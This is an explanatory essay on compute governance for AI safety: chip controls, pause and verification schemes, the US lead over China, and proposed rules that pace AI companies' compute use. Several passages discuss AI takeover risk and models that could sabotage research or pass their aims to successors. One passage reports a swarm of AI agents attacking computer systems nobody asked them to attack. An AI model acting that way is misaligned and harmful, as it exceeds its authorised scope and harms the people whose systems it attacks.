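# The place of compute governance in theories of change for AI safety

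## How control of computing power is meant to make AI safer

Compute governance means using control over AI chips, or knowledge of where they are and what they are being used for, to influence how people develop and deploy AI. The most capable AI systems need a great deal of computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips that very few firms can make. Compute governance includes export controls on chips, laws that apply only to models above a certain size, and proposed treaties under which states would inspect one another's data centres.

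Governments have taken an interest in chips for industrial and military reasons. People who work on AI safety are interested in them because they fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to keep it under control. Research on that problem takes time, and controlling chips looks like one of the few ways a government could provide more time for it.

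### Chips, operations and training runs

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Inference runs the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing code. The same kinds of chips can do both, but a leading training run uses tens of thousands of them for weeks or months, while a single copy of the finished model needs perhaps a few dozen, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Many copies run at once, so inference still uses a lot of compute in total. Estimates from around 2021 put it at 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning and 90% of machine learning work at Amazon's cloud business. Frontier companies divide their compute differently. Epoch AI's *AI Chip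 Users Documentation* (2026) attributes most of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending to research and training.

The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation. Chips come in many models, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent: the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which at its peak performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 90 days. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so suppose also that they reach 40% of their peak speed on average. Then

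20,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The 40% is an assumption, and the answer is proportional to it. The answer also roughly halves if the developer trains with 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes at about half the speed. A rule that applies above some number of FLOP therefore has to specify how to count them.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. That much computing power could in principle complete the three-month run above in about a day.

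### Why chips make a better target than code

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people to combine them. Researchers have found that a model's basic performance improves smoothly with more training compute, and the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. But compute's importance alone does not make it governable. Algorithms are important too, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

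Sastry and colleagues base their argument on four properties of compute. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they draw so much power: 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and in 2023 the world had only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts. Chips are also excludable. Whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. Compute is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do with talent. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

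The paper gives Nvidia over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips, but that figure dates from 2023 or earlier, and chip design has since become less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs, plausibly made up more than half of Anthropic's fleet. Manufacture is therefore a tighter chokepoint than design. Detection also has limits, because a satellite can find a large building with a large power supply but cannot show which computations are running inside, and most big data centres do ordinary, non-AI work.

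Sastry and colleagues expect rules on how people use finished models, like those governments apply to most products, but think these would not be enough on their own for the worst risks. A copy of a model can run on few enough chips to escape notice, and anyone who steals the weights would ignore licensing rules. Some dangers could also arise within the developer before a model is released. Training is easier to oversee because it is large, slow and happens in few places.

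"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes how overseeing chips could help a government see who is building what (visibility), influence who gets to build (allocation), and respond when someone breaks a rule (enforcement). Using these abilities to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI takes several further steps, and people who favour compute governance do not all have the same steps in mind.

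### Four theories of change

A theory of change states the causal steps that should lead from an action taken now to an intended outcome. Writing one out is useful mainly because it shows which step is most likely to fail. Compute controls are part of four such theories. All four assume that AI abilities will continue to depend on large amounts of compute, an assumption that weakens as better algorithms achieve the same abilities with fewer chips. Each theory also has its own weak point.

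The simplest argument is that limiting compute gives safety researchers more time. If a government restricted the supply of chips, companies would train their next systems later. Researchers could use the delay to learn how to test and control those systems, so that developers would know enough to handle them when they arrive. Sastry and colleagues sketch two ways to limit the supply. A yearly quota on chip production would be crude, because it would raise prices for everyone and leave the market to decide who gets the chips. A "compute reserve" would give finer control. One or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market price, then sell or lease them at a rate of their choosing. In the paper's illustration, the reserve reviews the evidence on safety every six months and fills only half of each order if progress looks too fast. Sastry and colleagues are wary of the idea,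 because societies rarely give officials the power to set the pace of a whole technical field.

This chain of reasoning depends on delay making AI safer. Delay also postpones the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might cure diseases and reduce other dangers. Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic who writes on the subject in a personal capacity, has roughly estimated how much safer AI must become to justify the wait. The estimate uses a death rate of 0.75% a year for people now alive and a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. It also makes the assumption, generous to the case against delay, that safe superintelligence would abolish both. A year's delay is then worth having if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whether one counts the survival of civilisation or the lives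 of people now living. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. But each year of delay has to bring such a reduction, however dangerous AI is at the outset, so a year in which safety research stalls is not worth the wait.

Enforcing a pause requires preparation as well as scarce chips. The pause may be immediate, or conditional, taking effect only if an agreed warning sign appears. Before any emergency, a government finds out who runs the large clusters and decides what would trigger a stop, such as a worrying test result or a serious accident. When the trigger comes, it orders operators to stop training runs above a set size. They obey because it can cut off those who refuse. Developers then make the case that the next step is safe, and the government lets them proceed. Carlsmith calls the preparatory work "building the brakes" and puts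 unusual emphasis on the final step, letting developers proceed. A regime that can only forbid training cannot use the safety research that the pause was meant to allow time for, and fewer parties will want to join it. On this view, it is better to repeat the same test at each new level of ability than to plan for one long pause after which the race resumes.

The critical step is being able to stop an operator who does not want to stop, because without that power a pause is voluntary. A determined government can use courts, police and control of the electricity supply within its own borders. But to halt training while letting existing models keep running, it would need to tell the two uses apart on the same chips. Engineers have proposed hardware mechanisms that would limit how many chips can connect to one another, let an authority disable chips remotely, or require several parties to consent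 before a large training run starts. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues judged that some compute-based policies were already being trialled, while others still needed basic research.

No one can force rival states to comply the way a government can enforce rules at home, so the third theory of change tries to use information instead. States declare their chips, and each checks the other's declarations against manufacturers' sales records, satellite images and power use. Inspectors or monitoring devices check that the declared chips are doing only permitted work. Each side can then estimate the most computing power the other might be hiding. Since neither fears that the other is racing in secret, both can develop AI more slowly.

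Whether knowledge of that kind is enough depends on what the rivals want. An AI race may be a stag hunt, a game in which each player is content to cooperate provided the others do. Carlsmith gives a small example. Suppose the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is going to rush, you have good reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning the race may well not be worth that. Reliable information about the rival can then do much to secure cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe an AI race, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, so information helps only if cheating is then punished. Carlsmith's percentages are invented, and a leader who thinks the danger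 imaginary will rush in any case.

Verification depends most on limiting how many chips could be hidden. Inspectors will never find every chip, so they need to establish that the ones they miss could not support a covert project to build the forbidden system before the other side noticed and reacted. A related quantity is breakout time, which is how long a party that openly abandons the deal would need to build the system. Carlsmith guesses that a large and committed coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years that nobody was building catastrophically dangerous AI. Confidence over decades looks much harder, because a secret team can improve algorithms on whatever compute the inspectors have missed.

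Differential slowing targets only the actors, systems or uses that a government considers dangerous. The government denies them chips through export controls or checks on cloud companies' customers, so they fall behind. More careful developers, now further ahead, can slow down to work on safety without losing first place, which people in the field call burning a lead. In another version, the government steers compute toward defences. Sastry and colleagues expect that chips too small or too common to regulate will eventually run models that are dangerous today. They suggest preparing for that by using large clusters, which can be regulated, to find software flaws before attackers do, for instance, or to build protection against engineered diseases.

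This approach works only if the government has correctly identified the more dangerous party, the restriction hurts that party more than others, and the favoured party uses its advantage to improve safety. If the favoured party uses it to go faster instead, the controls have only changed who is ahead.

### How much time each plan asks for

The same export rule or chip register can serve very different purposes in these chains. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this easier to see in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time they gain for safety work. "Misalignment" here means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend.

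| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Almost none |

The last plan on the list is Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one forecaster's judgements, and the ranking of the plans is more informative than the exact percentages.

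The less time a plan provides, the less it depends on compute controls. Plan A depends on them heavily because states that distrust each other have to limit hidden chips to a small number for a decade, while better algorithms make each hidden chip more useful. Plan B can tolerate more leakage because smuggled chips shorten an American lead of one to three years but don't necessarily end it. The months available in Plan C come from an advantage the company already has, so chip policy matters only to the extent that it helped create or protect that advantage. Plan D requires no control over anyone else's chips, only a share of the company's own. After weighing how likely each level of political will is, Greenblatt concluded that most effort should go to Plans C and D, which depend least on compute governance.

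The meanings of the letters have since shifted a little. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that Greenblatt co-wrote, uses them for similar plans. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to the *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company's lead is 1 to 12 months in the accompanying roadmap for Plan C.

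Political interest in slowing AI development grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington to help build a slowdown plan (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). In September, Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, testified before a US Senate subcommittee (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*).

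AI itself kept advancing. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By January 2026 METR was adding longer tasks so that the test could still measure the best models. If a company pauses for nine months, the most that Plan C offered in 2025, a rival that continues at the seven-month pace can more than double its models' time horizon.

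## Keeping a lead over rival states and spending it on safety

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI want the United States to use its control of chips to widen its lead over China. They hope American developers will then use up that lead by taking the time to make the next systems safe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed an early version of this idea in 2024 and called it an "entente". As Carlsmith summarises it, a coalition of democracies, presumably led by the United States, would use rewards and penalties to bring other countries into a global regime for governing AI. Anthropic's essay *2028* (2026) states the idea more fully and describes two possible worlds. In one, the US government has clamped down on chip smuggling and on the copying of American models, and American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the government has failed to act, and Chinese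 models are only a few months behind.

### From chips to time

Anthropic argues that compute helps developers find better algorithms as well as do larger training runs, because researchers need chips to run experiments. It argues that this will matter more as AI systems do more of the research themselves, so a lead in chips should grow into a lead in algorithms. According to one forecast that Anthropic cites, the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to another analysis it cites, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if America tightened its restrictions.

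It is possible to make a rough conversion from chips to time. With training compute doubling about every six months, a developer with one-eleventh of the leader's compute needs about 3.5 doublings to reach the leader's present position:

6 months × log₂ 11 ≈ 21 months.

That is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. It is also consistent with *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog essay that equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. The calculation assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's has, and that both countries put the same share of their chips into their best models.

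Anthropic gives several reasons why such a lead would make AI safer. When Chinese developers are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to pass safety rules for fear of losing ground. A comfortable lead would ease both problems. It would also leave the most advanced systems with developers who seem to take more care. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. A US government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking technique was used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is clearly ahead.

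Using the lead for safety could greatly reduce the risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Strict American limits on the risk each company may take lower that chance to around 40%, while keeping the US ahead of China. The numbers are illustrative, and the AI Futures Project is highly uncertain about how hard AI will be to control.

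Anthropic says much less about how the lead would be spent. Its essay mentions "breathing room" in which democracies could set rules and norms, but contains no pledge to slow down. In its good scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so nobody is spending it. Anthropic also describes the competition as a continuing contest without a finish line, which leaves no obvious moment when the leader can safely ease off. The company also has a commercial interest here, since the labs that copy its models compete with it.

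### How large the lead is

The measured lead is much shorter than 21 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated. CAISI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, assuming that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points on this scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

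By DeepSeek's own figures, the same model was only about two months behind. The estimates differ because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% against GPT-5.5's 100% on a published mathematics competition, but 44% against 78% on a software test that CAISI built and kept private. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not, so private tests are better evidence. *How far behind are open models?* pools results from 17 benchmarks and shows the same pattern. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

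Many estimates of the Chinese lag measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of these estimates. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, looked only at hacking and related skills. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open-weight models and looked up when a proprietary model had first reached the same score on a common index.

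| Estimate | Who is behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, average since January | 4 months |
| AI Futures Project, summer 2026 | China | 4 to 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
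| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model | About 3 months |

Some observers think the United States has been widening its lead over China since mid-2026. The AI entrepreneur Qi 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), points to the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65 points, and OpenAI's and Google's best models have 62. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in late October, adding harder engineering and research tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. Qi thinks the new tests reveal a gap that earlier ones had hidden. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could be up to nine months.

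The lead also varies by skill. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series. It scored 32.2% on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that American models gained the ability to run any code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 scenarios, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

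All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the American lead longer than it looks. But Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have also begun to keep their best models closed, in which case the open-weight figures overstate China's lag. A reasonable estimate of the general lead in late 2026 is three to ten months, and the better-designed tests support the upper half of that range.

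### How copying shrinks the lead

Chip counts suggest a lead of nearly two years partly because they miss the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad. They also don't account for distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer skips much of the experimentation needed to find out what works, so it needs fewer chips to nearly match the stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models for distillation.

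A follower that depends on copying has less to copy when the leader slows down. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if American companies slowed their work. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because it probably matters a lot and looks relatively easy to fix.

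The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether, although the current gap is only four to eight months. Together these figures imply that, without new American work to draw on, China would advance at between one third and two thirds of the present American pace. Suppose that the gap is six months and that China's own pace is half of America's. A complete American halt would use up the lead in 12 months. If American companies instead continued at a quarter of their present speed, the lead would last

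6 ÷ (0.5 − 0.25) = 24 months.

The true figure would be lower, because Chinese developers could copy whatever American models appeared in the meantime. They might also speed up as their own AI systems took over more of the research.

Theft of a model's weights is more damaging than distillation because the thief gets the whole system at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined state. If they race to build superhuman AI before fixing this, China could steal the system almost immediately, and the United States would lose its lead when it most needed it. Slowing down while improving security might narrow the gap at first, but it could leave the United States with a longer lead at the most dangerous stage.

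### Burning a lead and dropping out

A developer can hold back without anyone else's agreement. Carlsmith distinguishes burning a lead from dropping out of the race, in which a developer slows or stops even though others will overtake it. A developer might drop out because it thinks continuing is too dangerous, because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, or because it wants to act as it hopes others in its position would. After dropping out, it can still do safety research and share the results with everyone, and it can probably devote more of its resources to this work than before.

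Neither dropping out nor burning a lead does much to restrain other developers. When a careful company drops out, the remaining ones still pose the same danger. A company that burns its lead has only as much time as the lead provides, and Carlsmith points out that this may be very little if everyone is racing to build up a lead to burn later. The advantages of acting alone are that it needs no treaty or inspectors and creates less pressure to put all AI development under one authority.

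A national lead is harder to use for safety than a company's lead, because no single company controls it. On the index that Qi discusses, OpenAI and Google are 3 points behind Anthropic, and the best Chinese model is 18 points behind. If Anthropic alone stopped for six months, it would probably lose first place to an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up, and stopping long enough to use up the whole national lead would mean dropping out of the race. Only the companies acting together, or a government that can bind all of them, could use the American lead over China for safety.

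### Whether anyone would spend it

The companies have strong commercial reasons to keep going. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf doubts that such an industry should police itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar point. According to Quartz, his January 2026 essay concluded that the prize was too attractive for anyone in the race to be trusted to slow it down.

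Uncertainty about the size of the lead also discourages spending it. A government that thinks it may be three or nine months ahead can spend only three months without risking falling behind. Better measurement would help, but a rival's unreleased models are hard to measure.

A lead is also useful for things other than safety. In Anthropic's good scenario, an overwhelming American advantage deters aggression, attracts allies and wins markets for American AI, and each month of slowing down reduces those benefits. Politicians can also treat a lead as proof that nothing needs to change. The July test, which showed Kimi K3 well behind, was evidence that the United States had room to slow down. InternetUA reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, instead treated the result as a success for light regulation and warned against unnecessary rules.

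Safety rules would use up little of a large lead. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the rules under discussion in 2025, mainly requirements to test for dangerous abilities and to disclose safety plans, would cost about 1% as much as a training run. Later demands, such as outside audits, might add another 1%. An American company able to train a model ten times larger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times larger. By the conversion above, losing 2% of compute shortens the lead by about five days. This is a good argument against the claim that such rules would make America lose the race to China, but companies could follow all of them without slowing down, and a real pause would use up months of the lead.

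Alarming events may persuade leaders to do more. Carlsmith expects political will to change as people see direct evidence of the dangers and as AI touches more of their lives. Amodei's position changed during 2026. In its May essay, Anthropic called for a longer lead without mentioning a slowdown. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to Karpf.

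Companies' use of earlier leads is less encouraging, though the evidence is thin. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which could find and exploit software flaws by itself, only to selected partners. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic had used its lead to give defenders a head start, which is a real safety benefit, but restricting access did not slow the development of the next model. Releases also did not obviously slow after Amodei's September essay. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5.1 appeared around the start of September, and its stronger successor was leading the field by early December. The successor may have been nearly finished when Amodei wrote the essay, so its release is only weak evidence against a slowdown.

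The share of compute that companies give to safety research would be a useful test, but there is no good public series of figures. The AI Futures Project has proposed a legal minimum that would start at about 5% and could rise to 25%. OpenAI had voluntarily promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superintelligence, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

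Governments have rarely been in a comparable position. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but kept building and testing bombs while the talks made no progress. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because a bomb doesn't pursue aims of its own, and a government that believed its AI might do so would have a selfish reason to stop.

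### Commitments that would make the plan credible

A leading state can easily promise to slow down later, but it would have to keep that promise when AI is most valuable and its rival seems most threatening. Outsiders therefore have good reason to doubt the promise unless the state has already made it hard to break.

First, the commitment must cover every leading American developer, since each would otherwise fear losing its place to the others. Amodei seems to accept that voluntary action is not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has already taken towards them. A law would be harder to abandon than a company policy, although a later government could repeal it.

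The commitment should also specify the point at which the slowdown begins. The AI Futures Project suggests the stage at which companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its team members' median forecasts for that stage range from 2027 to 2030. Waiting until then is risky, because AI may be well past that stage by the time everyone agrees it has been reached. An earlier small-scale trial would show whether the arrangements work.

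The government would then need to decide how much of the lead to spend. It could regularly run private tests on American and Chinese models, including the American companies' unreleased systems, and allow faster development again if the gap fell below an agreed number of months. Under a similar proposal from the AI Futures Project, regulators would tolerate more risk if China accelerates and less if it introduces comparable rules. Tying the slowdown to the size of the gap makes it easier to accept, but also gives companies an incentive to exaggerate how close China is. Independent auditors with the same access as employees could check the state of the models and whether the companies were using the time for safety research.

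China would also have to believe that the lead was for safety. If the United States cuts off China's chips and talks of overwhelming advantage, Beijing will probably conclude that America wants to dominate it and will try harder to catch up. A public American offer to slow down further if China did the same would give Beijing a reason to respond differently. Anthropic supports dialogue with Chinese experts but does not make such an offer in its essay. The AI Futures Project expects that domestic action without Chinese cooperation would gain about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades.

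## Slowing AI companies at home through rules on how compute is used

Even a one-year delay in AI development could be valuable for safety research, and a government can slow the companies on its territory without a treaty. It can pass laws that bind all of them, send auditors into their offices and punish those that don't comply. Advocates call this approach "pacing the frontier", which means delaying AI systems above a given level of ability without necessarily stopping progress.

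### The pacing movement of 2026

The phrase spread with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter in which AI workers called for an international effort to develop tools for a slowdown. In August, the AI Futures Project published draft rules that the United States could adopt on its own.

Dario Amodei came out in support of slowing AI development in September. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks, so safety researchers could have learned little from them. By 2026, AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies use it well.

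Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, since it can do so without anyone else's consent.

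According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In October, Altman took staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

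The US government preferred voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Voluntary standards do little to reassure a company that its competitors will slow down too.

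US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, so AI companies that promised each other to slow down could be breaking it. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talk of common limits. A law would largely avoid this problem, because companies can obey the same rule without making an agreement with each other.

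As late as November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and predicted that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if no one worked out a better one. The AI Futures Project had made one of the more detailed attempts to specify what the law should require. It suggested that the government start with the simplest rule and then move to better ones that are harder to administer.

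### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The simplest rule is a temporary pause, in which the government orders AI companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers and to leave any remaining chips idle. Companies keep earning money from their existing models but have no chips left to train new ones. A company could prepare by generating a large stock of training data, and its human researchers could keep looking for ways to run existing models more efficiently during the pause. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

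Those later rules would, for example, require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That would leave at most 5% for capabilities research, which aims to make models more able.

Suppose a company has the equivalent of one million H100s. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company under no restrictions uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, while most of the rest runs safeguards or stands idle. The 70/25/5 rule would change the main items as follows.

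| Use of compute | Without the rule (H100-equivalents) | Under the rule (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 640,000 | 50,000 |
| Outside customers | 190,000 | 700,000 |
| Safety and other non-capabilities research | 40,000 | 250,000 |

Capabilities research would have about one-thirteenth of its former compute. The effective cut would be smaller, because safety research also produces ideas that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes this effect is worth another 5% of the company's compute, which would give capabilities research the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a little under a sixth of what it had before.

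The rule would not prevent large training runs. The 90-day run on 20,000 H100s described earlier would take 36 days on 50,000, though the company would have to stop all its other experiments during that time. The limit is also a share of a company's compute, so the amount it allows grows as the company buys chips. After its fleet had doubled between three and four times, this company would have as much compute for capabilities research as it had at the start.

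The 70/25/5 rule is a form of differential slowing by use. Unlike an export control, it leaves every chip with its owner and reduces only capabilities research. The company in the example could serve nearly four times as many requests as before, which would partly compensate it, although it might have to cut prices to find that many customers.

A company could cheat, for example, by paying an outside firm to generate training data on the "customer" chips and send it back, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The proposal therefore bans companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, and requires auditors to check that the customers are real.

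Safety research is harder to police, because much of it also improves capabilities and the company understands its own work better than any regulator does. The AI Futures Project would have auditors enforce publication instead of judging what counts as safety research. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But if companies had to publish everything, they would keep their best code out of safety experiments, and the results might not apply to the models they sell. The proposal would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals how a model is built. The minimum share of compute for safety research would start at about 5%, so that companies could do little harm by misusing all of it.

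### Limiting which models can do AI research

Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This rule targets the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. It also delays when a model could sabotage research or pass its aims on to its successor. Companies could sell a new model before they were allowed to use it in their own research, which would give the public more time to adapt.

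The rule would slow companies most if AI greatly sped up research, which is also when the danger would be greatest. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself can therefore accept the rule as nearly harmless.

Auditors would have to read records of what models did and decide whether it counted as AI research. Exceptions for safety research would be useful, but a company could disguise other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI to assist safety research only on the compute reserved for published work.

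In its modelling, the age limit allows faster progress than minimum shares while AI is relatively weak, and slower progress once AI is more capable. The later *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by two people who work on these proposals, tentatively rated a cap on capabilities compute as equal to an age limit or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows companies immediately while an age limit has more effect in the long run.

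### Why fixed rules slow the wrong stage

The AI Futures Project considers it a serious flaw that both kinds of rule, especially fixed shares, gain most of their time while AI is still relatively weak. Suppose that at full speed AI would take 12 months to go from automating programming to matching the best human researchers, and then 2 months to go far beyond them. A rule that made all progress three times slower would add 24 months before AI matched the best researchers and only 4 months afterwards. Extra time is worth more in the later period because the danger is greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety research.

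A limit on risk would avoid this problem. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below a maximum, such as 1% a month. That is an extraordinarily high limit. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be

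1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%.

The AI Futures Project proposes a figure of 1% a month for the risk of an AI accident that could kill everyone, because it doubts that the United States could get the risk much lower while staying ahead of China. Per hour, that risk is about 14,000 times higher than the chance of catastrophic failure that US aviation rules allow, which is one in a billion per flight hour.

Under a risk limit, a company could advance quickly when it had good evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to choose a safer design that needed ten times as much compute, or to withdraw a model it caught trying to influence its successor. A fixed share of compute would give it no reason to do either. But risk estimates depend on judgement, so companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. It is easier to prove that a company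 has cheated on a compute share than on a risk estimate.

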